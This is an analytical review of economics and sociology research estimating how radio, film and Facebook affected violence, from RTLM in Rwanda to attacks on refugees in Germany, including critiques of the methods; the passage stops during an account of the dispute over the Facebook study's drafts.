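Rwanda's broadcasting agency gave him the height, power and frequency of the station's two transmitters. By its figures, which differ from the technician's testimony, the Mount Muhe transmitter had 1,000 watts, ten times the power of the one in Kigali. He entered these details and a digital map of the terrain into the Longley-Rice model, which engineers use to predict signal strength. The model divided the country into cells of 90 by 90 metres. A cell counted as covered if the predicted signal was strong enough for an ordinary radio, although reception actually fades gradually. Each village's coverage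 was the share of its area that lay in covered cells. The average was 18.5%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points.

RTLM's founders chose to put their main transmitter in a region that was the political base of Hutu extremists and had relatively few Tutsis. Comparing villages near the transmitters with villages far away would therefore mix the effect of the broadcasts with these differences. To address this, Yanagizawa-Drott controlled for distance to the nearest transmitter. He also controlled for each village's average altitude and how much its altitude varied, since high villages get better reception and may differ from low ones in other ways. And he compared villages only with others in the same commune. Most of the remaining variation in reception comes from the terrain between a village and the transmitter. For example, of two villages in one commune at similar heights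 and distances, one may have a clear line to the transmitter while the other sits behind a ridge.

To measure participation, he counted prosecutions in the *gacaca* courts, local courts that Rwanda created in 2001 to try genocide suspects. They prosecuted about 77,000 people as organizers, leaders or members of armed groups, which he calls militia violence. They prosecuted another 433,000 or so for killings and assaults outside such groups, which he calls individual violence. Because village names did not always match between sources, his sample contains 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages, with an average population of 4,850. For each village he estimated:

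log(h) = β·r + π·X + γ + ε

h is the number of people prosecuted, and r is the share of the village with RTLM coverage, from 0 to 1. X stands for the control variables and π for their effects. γ is a separate constant for each commune, which restricts the comparison to villages in the same commune. ε is everything else that affects participation. β is the effect, in logarithms, of going from no coverage to full coverage.

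With the full set of controls, β was 0.484 for all violence, which means that full coverage raised prosecutions by 62%. Few villages had close to full coverage, so the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage is more realistic. That increase raised prosecutions by 12% to 13% for all violence, depending on the controls, by 13% to 14% for militia violence, and by 10% to 11% for individual violence. These estimates are imprecise. The standard error of 0.235 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 157% for the effect of full coverage on all violence, and the result for individual violence is significant only at the 10% level.

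### Was the signal really random?

If hills distributed the signal by chance, villages with good and bad reception should otherwise be similar. Yanagizawa-Drott found no significant difference in population, density, the direction of slopes, or distance to towns, roads and the border. But the census recorded ethnicity only by commune, so he could not check for the most important difference, whether villages with better reception had more Tutsi residents and therefore more potential victims.

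He also ran a placebo test with Radio Rwanda, the state station, which had eight transmitters and much milder content. If villages with good radio reception were more violent for some other reason, such as being easier to reach, Radio Rwanda's signal should also predict violence, but it did not. With both stations in the regression, the coefficient for all violence was 0.560 for RTLM and almost exactly zero for Radio Rwanda. This gives only moderate support to the view that RTLM's content mattered, because Radio Rwanda's coefficient has a standard error of 0.275 and its true value could be almost as high as RTLM's estimate.

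The test also bears on whether prosecutions are a reliable measure of violence. After the genocide, Radio Rwanda served the new Tutsi-led government and could have encouraged witnesses to come forward, which would have raised prosecutions where its signal was stronger even if violence was no higher there. RTLM could not have had this effect because it went off the air in July 1994. Prosecutions may instead understate the violence in villages with good RTLM reception, because fewer witnesses survived where more Tutsis died.

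As a further check, Yanagizawa-Drott used a household survey from 1999 and 2000 in which women reported how many of their children had died. More children had died where RTLM reception was better, but only in families that had lived in the same village during the genocide, and the difference was mainly among sons. One would expect this pattern if the broadcasts had increased killing, because the killers disproportionately targeted males. The survey doesn't depend on courts or witnesses, but it includes deaths from other causes and leaves out families in which nobody survived.

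The broadcasts seem to have had less effect on villages in better-educated communes. Where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher, the effect of full coverage was about half as large. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. However, schooling was not randomly distributed across communes, so the evidence for this result is weaker than for the main one.

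### Spillovers and the national total

Straus's interviews suggest that broadcasts could affect people who never heard them, through neighbours who did. To measure this, Yanagizawa-Drott added a second variable to the regression, the share of people in other villages within 10 kilometres who had coverage. For militia violence its coefficient was 2.04, compared with 0.505 for the village's own coverage. But the surrounding villages had about 97,000 people between them, 20 times as many as the village itself, so the effect per person within range of the signal was only about a fifth as large for nearby coverage as for the village's own.

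Suppose courts prosecuted 60 people for militia violence in a hypothetical village, and coverage was 20% both there and in the surrounding villages. If the village had no coverage, the number would be 60 × exp(−0.505 × 0.2), or about 54. If the surrounding villages had none either, it would be 60 × exp(−(0.505 + 2.04) × 0.2), or about 36. The station therefore accounts for 24 of the 60 participants, 6 through signals that reached the village and 18 through signals that reached its neighbours.

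Yanagizawa-Drott found no spillovers from villages 10 to 20 kilometres away, and none for individual violence. These results fit interviews in which perpetrators described militias that drove in from surrounding areas and led larger attacks. Militia violence rose sharply only where a large part of the village had coverage, perhaps because men were more willing to join when many others had heard the same message.

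Errors in the terrain model could produce a false spillover estimate. Neighbouring villages tend to have similar reception, so nearby coverage might correct for errors in the figure for a village's own coverage. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that errors of the size engineers have found in the model would produce a coefficient of about 0.16. The lower end of his confidence interval was 0.53, so such errors are unlikely to explain the result. A more serious limitation is that little of the variation in nearby coverage was accidental. A village's commune, location, altitude and own coverage account for about 96% of it, and the estimate depends on the remaining 4%.

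To get a national figure, he set RTLM coverage to zero in every village, used the coefficients to predict how many people would still have taken part, and scaled the result up to the whole country. He repeated this 500 times, drawing the coefficients at random from the range implied by their standard errors, and averaged the results.

| | Prosecuted | Predicted without RTLM | Attributed to RTLM |
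|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence, direct effects only | 77,269 | 71,311 | 5,958 (7.7%) |
| Militia violence, with spillovers | 77,269 | 54,841 | 22,428 (29.0%) |
| Individual violence | 432,557 | 404,240 | 28,317 (6.5%) |
| All violence, with spillovers | 509,826 | 459,111 | 50,715 (9.9%) |

"Propaganda and Conflict: Evidence from the Rwandan Genocide" is the source of the widely quoted estimate that RTLM caused about 51,000 people, or 10% of participants, to join the genocide. Among militias, spillovers account for about 16,000 people and direct effects for 6,000. Across both kinds of violence, direct effects are still larger than spillovers, at roughly 34,000 people. The predicted total has a standard deviation of 21,358, which gives a range of about 9,000 to 93,000 people, or 2% to 18% of participants.

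Yanagizawa-Drott adds that the station caused about 50,000 deaths if deaths were proportional to prosecutions, but he calls this assumption speculative. Militia members made up 15% of those prosecuted, and each probably killed far more people than a civilian perpetrator did, so the share of deaths the station caused could be quite different.

The calculation also leaves out any effect RTLM had on the whole country. If the broadcasts helped hardliners in Kigali defeat moderates, as Straus suggests, violence would have risen in villages with and without reception, and comparing those villages would not reveal the increase. On the other hand, the government might have found another way to spread its message if RTLM had gone off the air. The figure is also weak evidence about peaceful countries. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a comment on an early draft,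 points out that an average effect measured in Rwanda in 1994 can't refute Straus's argument that such messages matter only amid wider violence.

### Reception is not listening

Nobody recorded who listened to RTLM, so Yanagizawa-Drott could estimate only a reduced form, without a first stage or a persuasion rate.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that this gap undermines the result. Danning worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American free-speech organization. He draws on research in Zambia and Kenya, where people carried portable radios to the fields and listened together in bars, markets and other people's homes. In Rwanda, one militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell a crowd what he had heard. Much of Rwanda's farmland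 is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. A village with coverage over 5% of its area might therefore have had about as many listeners as one with 13% coverage.

Danning also notes that 34% of households owned a radio, while only about 20% of the population lived within RTLM's reach. This is weak evidence that people without a local signal heard RTLM. The ownership figure comes from the 1991 census, two years before RTLM existed, and people could use their radios to listen to the state station, which covered 86% of the average village.

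Group listening would usually make the estimate too small. Suppose that listening raises a person's chance of joining the violence by 5 percentage points, and that 60% of adults listen in villages with a signal. If nobody listens in villages without one, participation differs by 3 points. If 40% of adults there walk to a hilltop or a friend's house to listen, the difference shrinks to 1 point. Yanagizawa-Drott's method would then miss most of the station's effect, including all the participation it caused in villages with no signal. Group listening can't create a false effect, and it would overturn the result only if a signal made no difference to listening. The link between signal and violence would then have to come from luck or from some other difference between villages.

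Danning's point about settlement patterns is potentially more damaging. In the decades before the genocide, the government encouraged rural families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms. If terrain influenced both where families settled and how well the signal travelled, the errors in measured reception would not be random and could bias the estimate in either direction. Terrain might also have affected how easily militias reached a village. Yanagizawa-Drott's controls for altitude, slope and roads reduce the risk of bias, and the Radio Rwanda test offers some reassurance, but neither eliminates it.

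Danning also suggests another explanation for the spillovers. The *gacaca* courts tried people where they had committed a crime, not where they lived. Militia members who heard a victim's name on the radio and drove to the next village to find that person would add to that village's count. The station would still have caused the violence, but by directing men who had listened, not necessarily by drawing in people who hadn't.

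### Prediction and later reanalysis

Danning also tested whether a village's RTLM coverage helps to predict how many people took part in the violence. He split Yanagizawa-Drott's villages at random into four groups, fitted the regression to three of them and predicted participation in the fourth. He did this for each group in turn, and repeated the procedure with 100 random splits. He calculated how often the regression correctly predicted which of two randomly chosen villages had more participants. For all violence, it was right 64.4% of the time when it included RTLM coverage and 64.5% when it did not. For militia violence the figure was 63.7% either way, and for individual violence it was 64.1% with coverage included and 63.5% without. None of the differences was statistically significant.

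In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, a summary for his employer, FIRE, Danning argues that if coverage doesn't improve predictions, it is unlikely to cause violence. That inference is too strong here. Danning gives the example of two villages in one commune, with 5% and 13% coverage. If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is exactly right, the second village should have about 4% more participants. But the number of people prosecuted per village averaged 389, with a standard deviation of 329, so a 4% difference would seldom change which of two villages ranks higher. The test would probably give much the same result whether or not the radio had the estimated effect. A cause can account for a tenth of the violence in a country and still be nearly useless for predicting where it happens. Danning accepts that his test doesn't prove the broadcasts had no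 effect. It does show that Yanagizawa-Drott's finding depends on a weak pattern in the data, which the wide confidence intervals also suggest.

Nyseth Brehm (2017), in *Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda*, compared 142 communes and, as Danning reports, found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. Such a comparison could easily miss a true effect of the broadcasts. It discards the accidental differences in coverage between neighbouring villages and relies on the broad pattern of coverage, which the station's founders influenced when they chose where to put the transmitters. Coverage was better in the north, while violence was greater in the south, where more Tutsis lived and the rebels arrived later.

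Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) posed a more serious challenge in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*. Using new data on RTLM's coverage and what they describe as more accurate measures of participation, they found no significant association between the two. A nonsignificant result can't rule out a modest effect, especially as Yanagizawa-Drott's own confidence interval extended almost to zero. But if the association disappears when the measurements improve, the figure of 51,000 can't be treated as established.

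Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with radio coverage. Straus had found little sign of this, but he had to guess at the station's range. Nyseth Nzitatira's team proposes that the broadcasts helped create a critical mass of people who started the killing locally. That would be consistent with the interviews, in which a small core of violent men recruited everyone else in person.

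Radio could have affected when the killing began without changing how many people eventually took part. Reception was poor in the commune of Maraba. The violence there started almost two weeks after the president's death, a day after his successor visited, and within four days most of the local Tutsi population was dead.

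## Other radio and film studies, 2009 to 2023

RTLM broadcast during a civil war, and its presenters told people to kill. Researchers have since studied stations and films in calmer places, often with the terrain method that Yanagizawa-Drott used in Rwanda. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) credit the economist Benjamin Olken with pioneering this method in a 2009 study of television in Indonesia. Most of the later studies measured votes, graffiti or membership of extremist groups, not attacks.

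### Votes, graffiti and membership

Many Croats live within range of Serbian public radio and listen mostly for its nonpolitical content. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, compared Croatian villages that could receive the station with villages that could not, about a decade after the war between the two peoples. Extreme Croatian nationalist parties won more votes in the villages with reception, and ethnically offensive graffiti was more common there. The broadcasts therefore made Croats more hostile to Serbs, although the station made them for Serbs in Serbia and was not trying to influence Croats.

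In a laboratory experiment that supports this reading, hearing Serbian radio increased Croatian participants' anti-Serbian feeling. Other differences between villages with good and poor reception cannot explain this increase. The effect probably depends on listeners' memories of the war, since programmes that offend Croats may not offend people in Serbia. Unlike survey answers, offensive graffiti is an act, but neither graffiti nor votes are evidence that anyone was attacked.

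Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in the United States, had tens of millions of radio listeners in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in the 1932 election, then turned against him, and later broadcast antisemitic and pro-fascist views. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021), Tianyi Wang used differences in signal strength caused by terrain to estimate the broadcasts' effect on voting. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points, and by more in counties with many Catholics. Coughlin's change of side allowed a second test, because if his broadcasts moved votes, places with a strong signal should have turned away from Roosevelt only after he did.

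Wang also found that pro-Nazi groups were more likely to appear where people could hear Coughlin. Such groups may make violence easier to organize, but many people join extremist organizations without attacking anyone.

### Nazi radio and older hatreds

In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the German government introduced pro-government political news on the radio. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that support for the Nazis then grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations broadcast in favour of the Nazis, and the effect reversed during the campaign for the March 1933 election, the last competitive one.

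This reversal is strong evidence that content mattered. If areas with good reception had just been less open to the Nazis, they should have stayed that way in 1933. Time displacement can't explain the reversal either, since only the content changed.

Once the Nazis were in power, radio propaganda also increased antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews to the authorities. A denunciation could lead to someone's arrest and death, so these outcomes are closer to violence than a vote is, even though the state used the force and not the informer. Propaganda worked best where antisemitism had long been strong, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death in the fourteenth century. Where antisemitism had been weak, the broadcasts had the opposite effect, and places with better reception were less hostile to Jews than similar places with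 worse reception.

A study that pooled all the towns would have measured only the net effect, which could be close to zero. Researchers can find such opposite effects only if they know how to divide the towns. They also have to interpret the division carefully, because medieval pogroms did not happen in a random set of towns. The towns that had them may have differed from the others in wealth, religion or trade as well as in their attitudes to Jews.

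### *The Birth of a Nation*

D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) portrayed the original Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist group of the 1860s and 1870s, as heroes rescuing white Southerners from Black men. About 10 million Americans, a fifth of white adults, saw it in its first two years. It is the only entertainment film in these studies that researchers have linked to killings.

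The film needed special projectors and an orchestra, so companies of 50 to 100 people took it from town to town for almost five years. Ang (2023), in *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate*, reconstructed this tour from 6,266 newspaper advertisements and 362 further showings in a trade magazine. It reached 621 counties. Larger and more urban counties were more likely to get the film, and market conditions also influenced when it came, so the dates were not random. The design instead requires that violence would have followed parallel trends in counties with and without a screening. For each county and week from 1913 to 1922, Ang estimated:

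y = δ + λ + Σ βτ·Showτ + ε

y is 1 if a lynching took place and 0 if not. δ is a constant for each county, which removes lasting differences between counties. λ is a constant for each state in each week, which removes anything that affected a whole state, such as a wave of unrest in the summer of 1919. Showτ marks how many months before or after the film's arrival the week fell, and βτ is the change in the chance of a lynching compared with the last month before the film arrived. ε is everything else.

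In the first five weeks, the weekly chance of a lynching rose by 0.0011, almost four times the average of 0.0003. The chance of a race riot rose by 0.00034, also about four times its average. Neither increase is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06 for lynchings and 0.30 for riots). Across 621 counties over five weeks, the estimates amount to three or four extra lynchings and about one extra riot. Only 15 of the counties that showed the film had any lynching or race riot in the following year.

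Ordinary standard errors may be unreliable with so few events, so Ang gave counties false arrival dates, drawn at random from the real dates in the same state, and repeated this 500 times. Only two of the 500 false schedules produced as large a rise in lynchings in the first month, which makes chance alone an unlikely explanation. For race riots, 7.4% of the false schedules produced as large a rise. The test is convincing to the extent that the film could as easily have come to a county on another county's date. It can't rule out that tour companies tended to arrive when violence was already more likely, for example when a local event drew crowds into town.

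The 1918 comedy *Mickey* helps to test this. It sold more tickets than *The Birth of a Nation* and should also have brought crowds into town, but Ang found little sign of more violence after it opened. Killings of minorities also rose in states where more people could see *The Birth of a Nation*, while killings of white people did not. State figures are coarse, but they include murders that the lists of lynchings leave out. For instance, a white man in Indiana reportedly shot a 15-year-old Black student just after leaving the cinema.

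The counties that had violence after a screening had larger Black populations and more past racial violence than the other counties on the tour. Ang suggests that the film helped existing racists coordinate. A lynch mob needs many participants, and a cheering audience would have shown potential participants how many neighbours shared their views. This pattern resembles the German one, but 15 counties are too few to establish it firmly.

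#### From the cinema to the Klan

The original Klan had dissolved in the 1870s. William Simmons founded a second one six months after the film's premiere and recruited with newspaper advertisements beside the film's showtimes. Its members burned crosses and wore white robes, customs from the film rather than the first Klan. By 1924 it had more than 4 million members.

Ang estimated the film's effect using an instrumental variable, whether a county already had a theatre in 1914. He estimated that a screening raised the chance that the county had a Klan chapter by 1930 by 66 percentage points. The simple difference is only 31 points, since 56% of the counties on the tour had a chapter and 25% of the others did. He attributes the gap between the two estimates partly to screenings missing from the newspaper archives. Another reason may be that the distributors preferred wealthy audiences, while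 the Klan recruited mostly from the lower middle class.

The exclusion restriction could fail here, since a town with a theatre might also have had more clubs, more business and more places for Klan organizers to speak. One check uses Kansas, where the governor banned the film. Counties with theatres there were not significantly more likely to get a Klan chapter. Kansas has only 105 counties, so this is weak evidence by itself, though the estimates were slightly negative. A second check uses the rest of the country, where counties whose first theatre opened after 1918, too late for most of the film's tour, were no more likely to have a chapter than counties with no theatre. If theatres had helped the Klan simply as places to meet, the later ones should have helped too.

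Ang also compared Klan membership across states and calculated a persuasion rate of 18%, or about one new member for every six native-born white men who saw the film. The underlying estimate has a p-value of 0.107, so the true rate could be far lower.

Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate"*, reanalysed the study and called its empirical work "ill-conceived and poorly executed". He argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise between 1919 and 1924 and its equally rapid collapse by 1927. The timing does make it harder to attribute the Klan's growth to the film, which toured from 1915 to 1919. The records contain only five chapters from before the end of 1919 and 1,047 by 1925, after the Klan created a recruitment department in June 1920. The film could still have made people more receptive to the recruiters, in which case both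 were causes. Timing is much less of a problem for the lynching results, because lynchings rose within weeks of a screening, but Kaestner criticises those results too, and they rest on a handful of events. Econ Journal Watch (2023), which published the critique, invited Ang to reply in a later issue.

A study of violence alone would miss some of the film's effects. In *Reconciliation Narratives* (2023), Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues found that screenings led to more patriotic language in public debate and more military enlistment. They collected their own list of screenings, which agreed with Ang's for 83% of the counties in both. Ang's result for Klan chapters holds with either list, so it doesn't depend on how he searched the newspapers.

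### Broadcasts that reduced violence or hostility

Radio broadcasts have also persuaded fighters to leave armed groups. Local FM stations urged members of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, later operated in neighbouring countries and recruited largely by abduction, to defect. In *The Reach of Radio* (2020), Alex Armand and colleagues compared areas that could receive these messages with areas where terrain blocked them, and tracked both as broadcasting expanded. The messages increased defections and reduced deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces. These effects varied with changes in local incomes.

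This is the clearest evidence among these studies that a broadcast can reduce killing. But besides arguments, fighters heard instructions for surrendering safely and messages from people who had already gone home. An abducted fighter who wanted to escape may have needed the instructions more than persuasion. The finding is therefore little evidence of whether a broadcast could restrain someone who wants to fight.

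Rwanda's new government used Radio Rwanda to try to replace Hutu and Tutsi identities with a national one. Blouin and Mukand tested 438 people in 52 villages, some with reception and some without. Because the government usually forbids researchers from asking about ethnicity, they classed people as Tutsi if they could claim from a fund for genocide survivors. In a memory test, villagers matched statements to pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men. People who think in ethnic terms tend to confuse men of the same ethnicity, so their mistakes show how they group the faces. In a trust game, each player decided how much money to entrust to a partner.

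| Measure | Difference in villages with Radio Rwanda |
|---|---|
| Grouping people by ethnicity in the memory test | 10 to 13 percentage points less likely |
| Choosing a partner from the other group for a shared task | 15.6 points more likely |
| Stated trust in the other group | 0.35 standard deviations higher |
| Money entrusted to the other group in private | 47% higher |

Trust within each group did not change, so the radio had not made people more trusting in general. Blouin and Mukand also adjusted for RTLM's old coverage and for genocide prosecutions, in case the villages' experiences in 1994 explained the differences.

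Rwandans can go to prison for expressing ethnic prejudice, which gives them a reason to hide it. Villagers without Radio Rwanda entrusted over 25% more money when others could see the amount than they did in private, while villagers with it entrusted similar amounts in both cases. Radio Rwanda therefore seems to have changed how people behaved in private. It is unclear whether it would do so without a government that controls the media and punishes dissent. The study measured trust and cooperation, which may make violence less likely, but it did not measure violence itself.

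### Paluck's experiment with norms

Paluck's radio experiment in Rwanda avoids most of the doubts about terrain because she assigned the programmes at random. A Dutch organization produced the drama she studied, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), about two fictional communities in conflict over land. One community attacks the other, while a young couple from opposite sides start a peace movement. The script never mentions Hutus or Tutsis, but listeners could easily recognize the parallel.

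Paluck sorted about a dozen communities into similar pairs and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear this drama and the other to hear the drama about health. Groups met once a month for a year and listened to four 20-minute episodes at each meeting, according to Blouin and Mukand, which adds up to 16 hours. Afterwards, interviewers asked separately about what participants believed and about how people in their community behave or ought to behave.

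The drama taught that prejudice builds up to violence step by step and that bystanders can stop it. Listeners were hardly more likely than the control group to believe this, but they were more likely to reject the idea that parents should tell their children to marry within their own group, and to say that people should speak up when they disagree with others. Blouin and Mukand describe these results as improved attitudes, which is accurate in the broad sense of the word. Paluck's narrower distinction is that people changed their view of what is acceptable without adopting the drama's account of how violence arises.

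She also observed a decision with real consequences. At the end of the year, the researchers gave each group a cassette player and recordings of the programme to share, and recorded the discussion of who should keep them. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to accept the first suggestion, usually to leave everything with a local official. In the groups that had heard the reconciliation drama, more people objected, and the group was more likely to take charge of the equipment together. Willingness to question an official is relevant because hundreds of thousands of people in the country had followed local leaders into a genocide.

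The behaviour measured was far removed from violence. People risk little by arguing about a cassette player, and nobody knows whether the same people would defy a militia. The study also covered few communities, and each made only one decision about the equipment. Everyone listened in a group, so part of the effect may have come from seeing neighbours laugh, cry or approve at the same moments, as the audiences for *The Birth of a Nation* did. People who listen alone would not see those reactions.

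### When neighbouring places resemble each other

Random assignment also protects Paluck's study from a statistical problem that affects studies based on maps. Nearby villages usually have similar radio reception, as well as similar soil, wealth, politics and history. Ordinary standard errors treat each village as separate evidence, even though many of them partly repeat one another.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 villages in 20 valleys, 50 in each. In the extreme case, all the villages in a valley have the same reception and the same level of violence, so the data contain only 20 independent observations. The ordinary formula, which assumes 1,000, produces a standard error about seven times too small (the square root of 50). A result that seems to lie 3.5 standard errors from zero, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries, actually lies only half a standard error away,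 and chance could easily produce it. Real villages are less alike than this, so the formula understates the standard error by less.

The economic historian Morgan Kelly showed how serious it can be in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Kelly examined 27 studies that use events in the distant past to explain present-day differences between places. He replaced the historical variable with noise made of random numbers that vary smoothly across the map, as temperature does. In most cases the noise explained the modern outcome at least as well as the historical variable had. Kelly later continued the project with the econometrician Timothy Conley.

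The danger is greatest for claims about long-run effects, because researchers usually compare one map of the past with one map of the present. Ang, for example, claims that counties that showed *The Birth of a Nation* had 1.2 more hate crimes a year per 100,000 residents between 2000 and 2018, an increase of 85% over the average. Over a century, many other regional differences could have produced a similar pattern. This is less of a problem for his lynching estimates, which compare the same county before and after the film arrived.

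Researchers can first calculate Moran's I, which shows whether the errors in a regression are more alike in nearby places than chance would make them. If the errors cluster, Conley's standard errors allow places within a chosen distance to be related, though the answer can depend on that distance. A method by Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson builds confidence intervals that remain valid under a worst case for how strongly places resemble each other. Researchers can also control for latitude and longitude, which removes broad regional trends, or run Kelly's test to see how often artificial noise predicts the outcome as well as the real signal does.

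A good design reduces the problem before any correction. Yanagizawa-Drott made comparisons within communes, which kept regional differences out of his result but did not remove similarities between adjacent villages. Adena's team studied the same transmitters as they carried opposite messages within a few years. A fixed regional difference might resemble the effect of one message, but its apparent effect would not normally reverse when the message did.

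Ang himself applied most of the statistical remedies to his results for Klan chapters. He found no significant clustering at a range of distances using Moran's I, and the effect stayed significant "or borderline so" under every correction. Independent researchers have closely re-examined only two of the cases, RTLM and *The Birth of a Nation*, and disputed the original finding in both. Nobody appears to have published a comparable retest of the German, Croatian or Coughlin results.

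## Social media and hate crime, 2017 to 2023

The radio studies relied on maps of where a signal reached. Researchers can't map exposure to Facebook the same way, because anyone in the country with an internet connection can open it, regardless of terrain. Two people in the same house can also see different posts, since an algorithm selects them based on each user's contacts and past clicks. Users write most of the material. A researcher could have recorded everything a radio station broadcast to a town, but nobody outside the company can determine what that town saw on Facebook.

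Researchers therefore looked for other accidents, such as server failures, the home towns of a founder's fellow students and the timing of a new law. An outage shuts the network down for hours or days, while the head start in users that the students gave their home towns can last for years. A law against hateful posts changes what people read but leaves the network running.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

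More than a million refugees reached Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them rose sharply. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) examined whether Facebook helped turn hostility into attacks. They first circulated the study in 2017 and revised it several times. A full draft from May 2019 describes the design.

Two German charities logged 3,335 incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Of these, 2,226 involved damage to refugee homes, including graffiti. Another 534 were assaults, 339 took place around anti-refugee demonstrations, 225 were arson, and 11 were still under investigation. So most of the "attacks" in the study were not strictly violence against people, although arson of an inhabited building can easily hurt someone.

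Because Facebook does not publish its number of users by town, Müller and Schwarz collected the accounts of 93,806 people who had posted, commented or liked something on the page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. They found a public place of residence for 39,632 of them, and measured each municipality's exposure to far-right material by the number of these users per resident. To measure how much hostility was circulating, they counted the posts on the AfD's page each week that contained the German word for refugee, which ranged from 2 to 259. Unlike other parties, the AfD let anyone post on its page and had no published rules against racist comments.

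Neither measure is much use alone. Towns with many AfD users may be more hostile to refugees for reasons unrelated to Facebook, and weeks with many posts may simply be weeks with alarming news. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at the interaction of the two, which is whether attacks rise more in towns with many AfD users when the page fills with posts about refugees. For each municipality m and week w, they estimated:

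A = β·(U × P) + γ·(C × P) + μ + ω + ε

A is the number of attacks per refugee, U is AfD users per resident, and P is the national number of posts about refugees. C is a set of municipality characteristics, such as income and the AfD's vote share, which may also make attacks there rise more in a tense week. μ is a constant for each municipality, ω is a constant for each week, and ε is everything else.

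In the 2019 draft, Müller and Schwarz illustrate β with two cities, Bochum and Hannover, which differ by about one standard deviation in AfD Facebook users per resident. When posts about refugees go from one standard deviation below average to one above, weekly attacks per 10,000 refugees rise by 0.013 more in the city with more AfD users. That difference is about 35% of the national average of 0.038. The AfD's vote share did not predict a similar reaction once the equation included the number of AfD Facebook users, so that number is not merely a proxy for how many people vote for the party.

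Posts about Muslims, Jews or the European Union on the AfD's Facebook page did not significantly predict attacks on refugees. The link between posts about refugees and attacks was also weaker in weeks when Germans were searching online for Brexit, Donald Trump or the 2016 European football championship. Both results suggest that attention to refugees mattered, rather than general anger among AfD supporters. But attention to refugees also came from television, newspapers and conversation. Residents of a town with many AfD users may react more strongly to the same news report, whether or not they see it on Facebook. The weekly constant cannot remove this difference, because it removes only what all towns share.

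### When the connection fails

Outages offer a way around this problem because they interrupt Facebook use without changing the news or a town's politics. Müller and Schwarz used both Facebook outages and local internet outages. They identified eight large Facebook outages across Germany from press reports. For local internet outages, they used a website where customers report faults, kept only faults lasting at least 24 hours, and selected the 313 most severe cases by comparing reports per resident across municipalities and weeks. Germany suited this design because prolonged internet faults were common and many people still used Facebook on a computer.

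| May 2019 draft | Internet outages | Facebook outages |
|---|---|---|
| What stops working | The internet in one municipality | Facebook across Germany |
| Number | 313 municipality-weeks | 8 |
| Attacks per refugee during an outage | About 70% lower | About 40% lower |
| β in normal weeks | 0.369 | 0.398 |
| Change in β during an outage | −2.037 | −0.327 |

If Facebook explains why towns with many AfD users react more strongly, β should fall to about zero when users can't reach the site. It fell to roughly zero during the Facebook outages, though the change has a standard error of 0.185 and is significant only at the 10% level. During the internet outages, β fell by more than five times its normal value, so it became negative. Müller and Schwarz attribute this larger drop to internet outages cutting people off completely.

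The small number of attacks is at least as likely an explanation. There were 3,335 attacks across 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks, so an average municipality had one attack every 149 weeks. At that rate, 313 municipality-weeks would contain about two attacks even without any outages, and the 70% fall amounts to one or two missing attacks. To test whether chance could explain the result, Müller and Schwarz assigned 313 false outages at random and repeated this 500 times. About 3% of the false sets gave a result for β at least as strong as the real one. The figure for Facebook outages was 5%. Chance alone is therefore fairly unlikely to explain the result, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

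In the published figures, outages are associated with 11% fewer posts, 24% fewer posts about refugees and a 12% lower probability of a hate crime. The first two figures are a first stage, which the Rwandan radio study lacked, and they confirm that outages reduced posting. The third is the reduced form, and it is much more plausible than a fall of 40% or 70%, although a probability and a count per refugee are not directly comparable. The larger fall in posts about refugees is a slight problem, because an outage should reduce posts on all subjects about equally. The outages may have coincided with quieter weeks for refugee news, when there would have been fewer attacks anyway.

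The exclusion restriction is that an outage affects attacks only by reducing exposure to social media. Outages could violate it because they also cut off news sites and email, and may keep a potential attacker at home waiting for a repair. Müller and Schwarz reasoned that such effects should be strongest where people use the internet most, and found no sign of this when they compared areas by broadband access and number of registered websites. They also considered whether outages merely prevented people from reporting attacks. The result held for incidents known from police or parliamentary sources, which are less likely to depend on a working connection that week.

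Facebook outages leave the rest of the internet running, which makes the restriction more plausible. But people also use Facebook to arrange meetings. If four men would have planned an arson attack in a Facebook group, an outage can prevent it without changing what they think or read about refugees. Chatbot outages are ambiguous in the same way.

### The dispute over the drafts

The first draft attracted attention long before publication. DW's *AfD Facebook posts spur anti-refugee attacks* (2017) reported a "direct link" between online hate and violence. In August 2018 the *New York Times* said in a long article about the study that attacks rose by about 50% wherever Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. Academics soon argued about both the research and the article, as Nieman Lab's *Is there really data that heavy Facebook use caused…erm, is correlated* (2018)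 recounts.

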